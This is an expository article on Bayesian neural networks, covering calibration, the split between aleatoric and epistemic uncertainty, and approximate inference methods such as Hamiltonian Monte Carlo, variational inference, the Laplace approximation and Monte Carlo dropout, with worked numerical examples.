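# Bayesian neural networks and the dependability of model predictions

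## What does a Bayesian neural network say about how far to trust a prediction?

A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights from data, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. The weights are the adjustable numbers that multiply and combine an input, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a sensor, layer by layer to produce an output. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights that fits the training data and discards every other set, including many that fit nearly as well. Bayesian training keeps all the sets and gives each a probability. A prediction is then an average over the outputs of the different sets, and the spread of those outputs shows how much the prediction depends on the choice of weights.

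That spread can help people decide when to act on a prediction and when to get help. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car whose camera network cannot confidently tell whether something is in the way. The car should rely more on its other sensors to decide whether to brake. Likewise, a doctor should take over a case when a diagnostic network's confidence is low.

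A single prediction is either right or wrong, so its outcome can neither confirm nor refute a claim of 90% confidence. Any statement about a prediction's dependability must therefore involve other cases. It may be about frequency, for example that nine in ten predictions made with 90% confidence turn out right. Or it may be about nearby inputs, for example that no small change to an image would alter the answer. A prediction can pass either of these tests and fail the other.

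### What softmax confidence leaves out

Ordinary classifiers already come with a number that looks like a measure of trust. The last layer of the network produces one raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these is the network's confidence in its answer. Adding up to 1 does not make them probabilities in any useful sense, though. For that they have to match how often the network is right, a property called calibration. To measure it, researchers sort a batch of test predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Suppose 100 predictions have a confidence of 90% and 80 of them are correct. The gap is 0.1. The expected calibration error is the average of such gaps,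 weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th bin and $n$ is the total number of predictions. If the same test contained 300 more predictions at 60% confidence, 180 of them correct, the error would fall to 0.025 because the added predictions' accuracy matches their confidence. The average can therefore hide a poorly calibrated bin, and it also depends on the number and width of the bins.

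Guo and colleagues compared a small 5-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The 5-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This is partly because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident in those predictions, so training keeps raising its confidence.

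Guo and colleagues also found a simple fix for poor calibration, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number fitted on held-out data. Newer architectures need this fix less. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that several of the most recent families were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Poor calibration on familiar data is therefore little reason, by itself, to use distributions over weights.

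Unfamiliar data is a harder problem. A network is calibrated with respect to a particular population of inputs, and in use it may receive inputs from a different population than the one it was trained and tested on, which is called distribution shift. Minderer and colleagues used examples including photographs degraded by blur or compression, and drawings and sculptures of objects that the network had learned from photographs. An out-of-distribution input is a more extreme case, of a kind that the training data did not contain at all. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that a network recalibrated on ordinary data can still be confidently wrong under shift.

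Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and then showed it photographs of house numbers, which fit none of those classes. The network's average confidence was 0.80 on the house numbers, compared with 0.95 on the CIFAR-10 test images. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

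They also proved that something like this must happen far enough from the data. The networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, an input that is scaled up without limit eventually enters one of them and stays there. From then on, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the scaling, the softmax exponentiates them, and the confidence in one class tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, under a very mild condition on the weights, and temperature scaling does not prevent it. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to valid images, but the house numbers were valid images and still received high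 confidence.

Softmax confidence comes from one set of weights and doesn't reflect whether the training data was informative about the current input. In *Bayesian Neural Networks*, Charnock, Perreault-Levasseur and Lanusse (2020) similarly criticize the usual practice of testing on held-out data, because good agreement there suggests that a network works but doesn't give the probability that a particular new prediction is correct.

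### From one set of weights to a distribution

The Bayesian approach treats the weights as unknown quantities and applies the ordinary rules of probability to them. Write $\theta$ for a complete set of weights and $D$ for the training data. The prior, $p(\theta)$, is the distribution assumed over the weights before any data are seen. The likelihood, $p(D \mid \theta)$, is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over the weights after the data have come in:

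$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The denominator, called the evidence, is a single number that makes the posterior add up to 1.

Ordinary training already uses most of these ingredients under other names. Goan and Fookes (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain that the choice of architecture and loss function fixes the likelihood. For a network that predicts a quantity using squared error, each training label's likelihood is a Gaussian centred on the network's output, and the data set's likelihood is the product over all examples. For a classifier, the data set's likelihood is the product of the softmax probabilities of the correct classes. Minimising the usual loss finds the weights with the highest likelihood. Adding a penalty on large weights, a common guard against overfitting, amounts to assuming a prior centred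 on zero and finding the peak of the posterior.

Charnock and colleagues use an example to show why the peak alone can mislead. Someone walks into a room and sees ten dice on a table, nine showing one and the last showing six, and then the dice disappear. If the dice were fair, the probability of nine ones and a six is 0.000017%. If each die was weighted to land on one 90% of the time and on six otherwise, the probability rises to almost 39%. If nine of the dice could only land on one and the tenth only on six, it is 100%. The last theory is the most contrived, but it has the highest likelihood. A prior can count against it, and a posterior still gives the other theories weight in proportion to their support.

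For prediction, the posterior takes the place of the single trained network. Given a new input $x$, the probability of an output $y$ is the average over all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. This is the posterior predictive, written here with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\bigl[\,p(y \mid x, \theta)\,\bigr]$$

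Suppose a network has only two possible weight settings, A and B, each with a prior probability of 0.5. If the training labels have a likelihood of 0.08 under A and 0.02 under B, the posterior probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. For a new scan, A gives a 0.9 probability of disease and B gives 0.3. The posterior predictive probability is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Ordinary training would have kept only A and reported 0.9.

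Real networks have far too many possible weight settings to enumerate, so software draws a sample of them and averages their outputs. In the procedure described by Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, the software draws a set of weights from the posterior, runs the input through the network with those weights, and stores the output. It repeats these steps and then summarises the stored outputs. If the sampled networks agree, uncertainty about the model is low, and if they disagree, it is high. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses 100 weight samples, so each prediction requires 100 passes through the network instead of the usual one.

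Jospin and colleagues expect inputs from outside the training distribution to produce high uncertainty of this kind. The theorem on ReLU networks suggests that this depends on whether the posterior contains networks that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Far from the data, each sampled network still gives one class a probability near 1, so the average of their outputs tends towards the share of networks that favour each class. That average is uncertain if the networks favour different classes, but if they all extrapolate the same way, it is as overconfident as any one of them.

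Bayesian neural networks are older than deep learning. Goan and Fookes trace them to a paper that put a prior over a network's weights and derived the posterior, but gave no practical way to compute it. Denker and LeCun then approximated the posterior but reported few experiments. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, turned the idea into a working method, with error bars on the weights and on the network's output. MacKay also used the evidence, the denominator in Bayes' rule, to compare network designs. A very flexible network spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it gives less to the one that occurred. The evidence therefore penalises needless complexity without any extra rule.

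In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, a 1994 Toronto thesis published as a book in 1996, Neal identified two difficulties that have persisted. Averaging over the posterior takes a great deal of computation, and a prior over weights has "no obvious relation to our prior knowledge", since nobody has opinions about individual weights. To address the problem of the prior, Neal studied what a prior over weights implies about the function the network computes as the network grows infinitely wide. In that limit, some priors favour smooth functions and others jagged ones, and a modeller may well have an opinion about how smooth the function should be. For the averaging, Neal used a sampling method borrowed from physics and obtained good results with large networks on small data sets.

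### Two kinds of uncertainty

An average prediction of 0.5 for each of two classes can arise in different ways. If the image is blurred beyond recognition, every well-fitting network may give 0.5. If the image is sharp but unlike anything in the training data, half of the networks may be sure of one class and half of the other. The first kind of uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and is called aleatoric. More data of the same kind would not remove it. The second comes from limited knowledge of the right model and is called epistemic. More data could reduce it.

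The usual way to separate them relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For class probabilities $p_k$ the entropy is $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome known for certain has 0. The decomposition is

$$\underbrace{H\bigl[p(y \mid x, D)\bigr]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[H[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

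The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the expected entropy, computed by averaging the entropies of the sampled networks' individual outputs. Subtracting it from the total gives the mutual information between the prediction and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the weights from the true label.

Take four sampled networks and two classes. The table gives the results in bits for four sets of outputs.

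| Probability of the first class from the four networks | Average | Total uncertainty | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

When all four networks give 0.5, the full bit of uncertainty is aleatoric, and labelling more examples like this one would not help. When two give 0.99 and two give 0.01, the average is the same, but 0.92 of the bit is epistemic, and a few labels could resolve it. Total entropy alone cannot distinguish these cases. The bottom row shows that the networks can be wrong even when they agree, because if all four share a mistake, both kinds of uncertainty are low.

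For networks that predict a quantity, variance can measure both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one network forecasts 20 degrees and another 24, each with a noise variance of 1. The aleatoric part is the mean of the noise variances, which is 1, and the epistemic part is the variance of the two forecasts around their mean of 22, which is 4. The total variance is the sum of the two parts, 5.

The row with 0.6 and 0.4 shows a weakness of mutual information. The networks disagree about which class is more likely, so a decision could depend on which network is used, yet the mutual information is only 0.03 bits. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether entropy and mutual information are appropriate measures of the two uncertainties, and whether the two should add up to a total. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient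 Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists properties that they found missing, among them that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. If the sampled networks spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, a reasonable representation of complete ignorance, the mutual information is about 0.28 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the networks disagree with full confidence, half giving exactly 0 and half exactly 1. There are alternatives, such as comparing the networks pair by pair, but the entropy decomposition remains the standard one.

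### Yardsticks

A Bayesian probability is a degree of belief that follows from assumptions. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that this probability will match a frequency in the world, so someone has to test whether it does. Calibration error is one such test, but it is weak by itself. On a data set with two equally common classes, a model that always answers 0.5 has a calibration error of zero, even though its predictions don't help distinguish the classes.

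Log-likelihood is a stricter measure. It is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Papers often report its negative, so that lower is better. In bits, the negative log-likelihood is 0.15 for a correct label with a probability of 0.9, 1 for one with a probability of 0.5, and 6.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. Confident mistakes are therefore penalized heavily, and a model that always answers 0.5 scores 1 bit every time. Only the true probabilities minimize the expected score. Log-likelihood can get worse while accuracy improves. In one of the training runs that Guo and colleagues followed, this happened on the test data as the error fell from 29% to 27%.

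Selective prediction tests whether a model's uncertainty is useful for making decisions. The model answers when its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise abstains, leaving the case to a person or a different system. If it answers 900 of 1,000 cases and gets 18 of those wrong, its coverage is 90% and its error rate on the cases it answered is 2%. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and should also reduce the error rate, and plotting one against the other shows the tradeoff. Only the order of the uncertainties matters, so a model whose confidence is uniformly too high can still do well if it is more uncertain about its wrong answers than its right ones.

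One also has to choose which measure of uncertainty to threshold. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) uses total entropy because it reflects both noise in the data and the limits of the model. With a threshold of half a bit, that rule rejects the first three rows of the table above. A rule based on mutual information, with the same threshold, would reject only the row in which the networks confidently disagree. It would accept the badly blurred image, even though the prediction there is little better than a guess.

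All of these measures average over a set of test cases, but an adversary chooses inputs deliberately. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model fail. In the common formulation that Feng and colleagues give, the attacker looks for the change $\eta$ that raises the model's loss the most without changing any pixel by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. The image looks the same to a person. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, since a better attack might succeed. A robustness certificate is a proof that the model's output keeps a stated property, such as the predicted class, for every input in a stated set, such as all images within $\epsilon$ of the original. It covers every possible attack within that set, including those nobody has thought of, but guarantees nothing about inputs outside it.

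### The posterior is out of reach, and conditional in any case

So far we have assumed that the posterior is known, but nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network of useful size. Computing it requires the evidence, an integral over every possible setting of all the weights. This integral has a closed-form solution in simple linear models, but no general formula exists for neural networks because their outputs are not linear functions of their weights. Brute force is also impractical, since trying only ten values for each weight in a very small network of 100 weights would require $10^{100}$ evaluations. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a review of validation methods for AI in physics, gives the same two reasons, high dimension and nonlinearity.

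The evidence is the same for every weight setting, so it cancels in the ratio of two settings' posterior probabilities, which is easy to compute. It is still hard to find the settings that matter, because a network's posterior has a great many separate peaks. Some peaks represent the same function, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes only the weights. A layer of 100 units therefore has $100!$ equivalent arrangements. Other peaks correspond to networks that behave differently on new inputs. Practitioners therefore approximate the posterior, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference, the Laplace approximation, Monte Carlo dropout or deep ensembles. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for more use of sampling, approximate methods typically replace the problem with a much simpler optimisation centred on one local peak. This is a serious loss,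 because much depends on networks that differ away from the data.

Even an exact posterior would depend on the modeller's assumptions. The prior is often chosen for convenience. Goan and Fookes explain that modellers usually assume a narrow Gaussian around zero because the weights of trained networks tend to be small and centred roughly on zero. The *probly* benchmark uses a Gaussian around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it uses one centred on the weights of an already trained network, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both choices are reasonable, but neither represents anyone's considered belief about the world. Jospin and colleagues argue, however, that every learning method contains some implicit prior, and that the Bayesian approach at least makes it explicit.

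The likelihood also rests on assumptions. If it gives the noise a single fixed variance, as in textbook regression, the aleatoric uncertainty will be the same for every input, whatever the data look like. The posterior covers only the weights of the chosen architecture. Charnock and colleagues stress that a prior over the parameters captures some of the epistemic uncertainty but not the doubt about whether the model's form is right. With unlimited data, the posterior narrows and the reported epistemic uncertainty goes to zero, which can happen even when no setting of the weights describes the data correctly.

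The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on these choices. Gillis and Trappenberg call it "a modeling convention" and add that the same variability may count as either, depending on the model and the features it receives. For example, a network might predict how patients respond to a drug without access to their age. If the response varies with age, that variation looks like noise, and adding more patients will not reduce it. If age is added to the inputs, the network can learn much of that variation.

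## How is the posterior approximated, and what does each method lose?

Researchers approximate the posterior in two main ways. They can collect weight settings with a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, or they can fit a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and draw weights from that. Both methods can miss peaks of the posterior. This is harmless if a missed peak only relabels hidden units, but if it contains networks that predict differently away from the data, the reported uncertainty will be too low on unfamiliar inputs.

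### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is the negative logarithm of the posterior, so probable weights lie in the valleys. To produce one sample, the software gives the particle a random push, follows its motion through many small steps, then decides whether to accept its final position. Each small step needs the gradient of the log posterior over the whole training set. Exact motion would conserve the particle's total energy, so any change $\Delta E$ is numerical error. The software accepts the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{-\Delta E})$, and otherwise keeps the old ones and counts them again. An energy increase of 0.5 gives a 61% chance of acceptance. This check, the Metropolis-Hastings correction, makes the samples approach the exact posterior as the run gets longer. The evidence cancels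 out of every step, so the software never has to compute it.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran the method on a 20-layer image network to get a reference for judging methods that need less computation. They recommend a path length of $\pi/2$ times the standard deviation of the prior. Their prior had a variance of 1/5, which gives a length of about 0.70, or 70,248 steps of size 0.00001. Each sample therefore took about 70,000 passes over the training data, whereas ordinary training of a network takes perhaps a few hundred. On CIFAR-10 they ran three chains of 290 samples each and discarded the first 50 of each chain, which left 720 networks. This took over 60 million passes in total, spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each prediction also requires running all 720 networks. Larger steps would reduce the computation,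 but when they raised the step size fiftyfold, the average acceptance probability fell from 72% to 12.5%.

Izmailov and colleagues checked whether the chains had covered the posterior by comparing the spread of the pooled samples with the spread within single chains. A ratio near 1 means that each chain has explored the same region as all of them together. The ratio was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but very large for some weights. The chains had evidently settled in different parts of weight space that give nearly the same predictions. This is good enough for prediction, although the test cannot detect a region that all three chains missed.

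### Samplers that use small batches

Ordinary training avoids full passes by estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics does the same and adds random noise at every step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Bigl[\nabla \log p(\theta_t) + \frac{N}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta_t)\Bigr] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t$$

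Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $N$ the number of training examples, $B$ the number in the batch, and $\xi_t$ standard Gaussian noise. Without the last term, this is ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The noise keeps the weights moving around a peak of the posterior after they reach it, and the software periodically saves a copy of them. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, each step takes 1/500 of the computation of a full pass through the data.

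These samplers are biased because, as Izmailov and colleagues explain, they leave out the accept-or-reject check and the random batches add noise. This distorts the distribution that the walk settles into. Smaller steps reduce the distortion but slow the exploration. Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a related method that adds momentum, has the same weakness.

Microcanonical Langevin samplers, a newer approach, simulate motion at a fixed total energy, chosen so that the positions visited still follow the posterior. Random noise changes only the direction of travel, and in theory its strength doesn't affect the final distribution. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) built a practical method on this in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*. They first train several networks in the usual way and start one chain from each, since a chain that starts from random weights can get stuck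 in an improbable region. Each chain takes 50,000 steps for warm-up and tuning and another 10,000 for sampling, with two gradient evaluations per step. The method was up to ten times faster than a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, partly because it drops the Metropolis-Hastings check. The energy error grows with the number of weights, so in a large network the check would reject nearly everything unless the steps were tiny. The method instead limits the error by tuning the step size, which leaves a small bias.

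Each of those 120,000 gradient evaluations per chain uses the full training set. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) instead computed gradients on small batches and used the batch noise as the sampler's source of randomness. They proved that this works when the noise is equally strong in every direction. Real batch noise is uneven, which makes the sampler drift away from the posterior. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with a known answer, their measure of squared bias was 0.003 with even noise and 0.245 with uneven noise. Rescaling each weight by a running estimate of its noise reduced the bias measure to 0.038.

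On large networks, the sampler also had to discard any step with an unusually large energy error. With this safeguard, it ran on an image model with 22 million weights. Sommer, Diao and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains because the rescaling treats each weight separately and ignores correlations in the noise. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) makes a similar simplification by modelling the batch noise as Gaussian with a separate variance for each weight.

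### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference turns sampling into optimisation. The modeller picks a family of simple distributions $q(\theta)$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(\theta) - \log p(\theta)]$, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Nobody can compute the divergence from the posterior directly, but the following identity gets around that:

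$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid \theta)] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid D)\bigr)$$

The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the lower bound shrinks the last term by the same amount. The bound contains only quantities that software can estimate. Its first part rewards weights that fit the data, and its second penalises distributions that differ from the prior.

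In the mean-field version, $q$ is a Gaussian with a separate mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight and no correlations between weights. This doubles the number of parameters to train. *Bayesian Neural Networks: Essentials* (Chang, 2021) describes the standard training algorithm, Bayes by Backprop. At each step, the software draws a random number $\varepsilon$ for every weight from a standard Gaussian, sets the weight to $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, and runs the network. With $\varepsilon$ held fixed, the loss is an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the usual gradient methods can adjust both. A prediction requires one pass through the network for each sample of the weights.

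The mean-field family loses correlations between weights, which can make predictions overconfident. Take a linear model with two weights whose training inputs all have the form (1, 1). The data then constrain the sum of the weights but barely constrain their difference. Suppose that in the exact posterior each weight has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between them is −0.99. The closest mean-field Gaussian gives each weight a variance of $1 - 0.99^2 \approx 0.02$, or a standard deviation of 0.14. For a new input (1, −1), the prediction is the difference of the weights. Its standard deviation is 2.0 under the exact posterior but 0.2 under the approximation, which is therefore ten times too confident about a quantity the data barely constrain. Minimising the divergence in this direction favours narrow distributions because it heavily penalises $q$ for putting probability where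 the posterior has almost none. For the same reason, a single Gaussian usually fits only one peak of a posterior that has several.

For years variational inference also scaled badly. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) recounts that ordinary deep-learning optimisers gave poor results on the variational objective, and that this led people to blame the objective itself. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, designed an optimiser for it called IVON. Like Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks, IVON keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one that scales the step. In IVON the second average, $h$, estimates the curvature of the loss. The software draws weights $\theta$ around the current mean $m$, computes the gradient $\hat g$ there, and forms

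$$\hat h = \hat g \cdot \frac{\theta - m}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h + \delta)}}$$

If the loss curves upwards, the gradient tends to be positive for weights drawn above the mean and negative for weights drawn below it. Multiplying the gradient by the weight's distance from the mean and dividing by the variance therefore gives, on average, the curvature $h$. The standard deviation is then $1/\sqrt{\lambda(h + \delta)}$, where $\delta$ is a penalty on large weights and $\lambda$ is normally the size of the training set. For example, with $\lambda = 50{,}000$ and $h + \delta = 0.02$, the standard deviation is about 0.03.

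Computing the standard deviations adds little work, so training with IVON takes about as much computation as with Adam. Shen and colleagues used IVON to train a 773-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2 from scratch, and report slightly better results than with AdamW, a variant of Adam. To make a prediction, users can run the network once with the mean weights or average its predictions over several samples of the weights. Shen and colleagues used 64 samples.

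IVON has two weaknesses. One is that users can set $\lambda$ by hand, and quadrupling it at the same curvature halves every standard deviation. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses $\lambda$ to control how varied a model's outputs are during reinforcement learning, which is sensible but means that the spread no longer reflects the data alone. IVON can also be unstable. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), it diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds on a network with 83 weights, even with the best settings from an exhaustive search. That paper proposes a rival method, and its network is far smaller than those IVON was built for, but the result suggests that success on large models doesn't guarantee success on small ones.

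### Variational inference over functions

Function-space variational inference puts the prior on the function itself, in response to the problem Neal raised about priors over weights. The prior can then directly express what a modeller might expect of the function, such as that it repeats every year. The prior is usually a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The objective looks the same as before, with functions in place of weights.

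The divergence term is difficult because it now has to compare two distributions over infinitely many function values. *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) showed that it equals the supremum, in effect the largest value, of the divergences over all finite sets of inputs. Software can therefore estimate it by comparing the two distributions at a chosen set of points. But the true value is often infinite. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020) proved that the objective is meaningless when the prior is a non-degenerate Gaussian process and the approximation is a well-behaved model with finitely many parameters.

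*Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) explains why the divergence from a Gaussian process prior can be infinite. A network with finitely many weights can reach only a small part of the space of functions, while the Gaussian process spreads its probability over the whole space. Ordinary Gaussians show the same effect when the approximation is much narrower than the prior. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and the approximation has $s$, that direction adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2)$ to the divergence. This is 1.8 for $s = 0.1$ and 6.4 for $s = 0.001$, and it grows without limit as $s$ goes to zero.

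One way to keep the divergence finite is to replace the Gaussian process prior with one that comes from a distribution over the weights of the same network, as Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) do in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They replace the network with a linear approximation around its mean weights, so that its outputs at any set of inputs are Gaussian. At every training step they draw several sets of "context points", compute the divergence at each set, and use the largest. Modellers can choose context points far from the training data to encourage high uncertainty there. But the linear approximation is accurate only when the weights vary little, and the objective doesn't directly constrain the outputs at inputs that the context points don't represent. The method also requires derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights,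 which take a lot of computation for large networks, so Rudner and colleagues treat only the last layer's contribution in full and use a single random draw for the rest.

Cinquin and Bamler keep the Gaussian process but change the divergence by adding a small constant $\gamma$ to the variances of both distributions. In the example above, with $s = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the contribution falls from infinity to 0.74. The training objective is then well defined, but it depends on $\gamma$ and no longer bounds the evidence. Researchers have not settled on a standard remedy, and *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) still describes the divergence between processes as rarely available.

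### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. Near the trained weights $\theta^*$, a peak of the posterior, the log posterior looks roughly like an upside-down parabola, and a Gaussian is the distribution whose logarithm is exactly that:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\bigl(\theta^*, H^{-1}\bigr), \qquad H = -\nabla^2 \log p(D, \theta)\,\big|_{\theta^*}$$

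The Hessian matrix $H$ describes the peak's curvature in every direction. The Gaussian is narrower in directions where the peak is sharper.

A model with one weight shows the whole procedure. Let the probability of class 1 be $1/(1 + e^{-wx})$, and suppose that training gives $w = 0.3$ and that the curvature there is 25. The variance is then 1/25 and the standard deviation 0.2. At $x = 10$ the logit is 3, so the trained model by itself gives a probability of 0.95. To average over the weight, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a standard formula that shrinks the logit according to its variance. With mean weight $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the new logit is

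$$z = \frac{m x}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,s^2 x^2}}$$

At $x = 10$ this gives 3/1.603 = 1.87, and the probability falls to about 0.87. At $x = 1$ the logit has hardly any variance, and both predictions are 0.57. The two predictions differ more far from zero than near it. As $x$ increases, the plain prediction tends to 1, while the averaged one never exceeds 0.92.

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that if a deep ReLU classifier with two classes has a Gaussian over its weights, even only those in the last layer, its confidence far from the data stays below a limit less than 1. Hein and colleagues had proved that an ordinary ReLU network's confidence can approach 1 there. The limit depends on the Gaussian's width, though, and may still be close to 1. Widening the prior lowers the limit, but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

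Computing $H$ is the main cost. A network with 11 million weights has a Hessian with about 120 trillion entries, so practitioners simplify it:

- A diagonal approximation keeps one number per weight and ignores correlations.
- The Kronecker-factored form treats each layer separately and writes its curvature as a product of two small matrices. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, it stores about 520,000 numbers in place of 69 billion.
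- Last-layer Laplace, as *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) defines it, fixes all the earlier layers at their trained values. With 512 features and 10 classes, the full Hessian of that layer has only 26 million entries.

The software library from *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) uses the last-layer form by default, and *laplax* (2025) offers similar tools for JAX. These simplifications don't seem to hurt predictions much. According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, a systematic comparison found that diagonal and last-layer versions often predict as well as more faithful ones, although *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) states that the Kronecker-factored form outperforms the diagonal one. However, good predictions don't show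 that the Gaussian resembles the posterior.

Drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the network often works badly, because many of the sampled networks no longer fit the training data. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the resulting underfitting as severe. Predicting with a linear approximation of the network around the trained weights remedies this. The usual curvature estimates already assume such an approximation, so the predictions are then consistent with how the Gaussian was fitted. The outputs become Gaussian, with the trained network's output as their mean, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that the prediction then has a closed form and takes a single pass. That pass must also compute derivatives with respect to the weights, so it takes more computation than an ordinary one.

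A Gaussian approximation describes one peak of the posterior and misses everything outside it. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) notes that in networks with more weights than the data can determine, the Hessian often has directions of zero or negative curvature, for which no valid Gaussian exists. Practitioners work around this with approximations that can introduce bias. The result also depends on how the model is parameterised. A Gaussian over a positive quantity and a Gaussian over its logarithm are different distributions, even when centred on the same network.

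### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. All units are normally on at test time, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching, runs the same input many times, and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. It adds no training computation for a network that already uses dropout, and each prediction requires one pass per sample.

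In the Bayesian interpretation of dropout, randomly switching off units amounts to drawing weights from a distribution in which the weights leaving each unit are either all at their trained values or all zero. Training with dropout then resembles variational inference over such distributions, although Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) observe in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the objective is not strictly an evidence lower bound.

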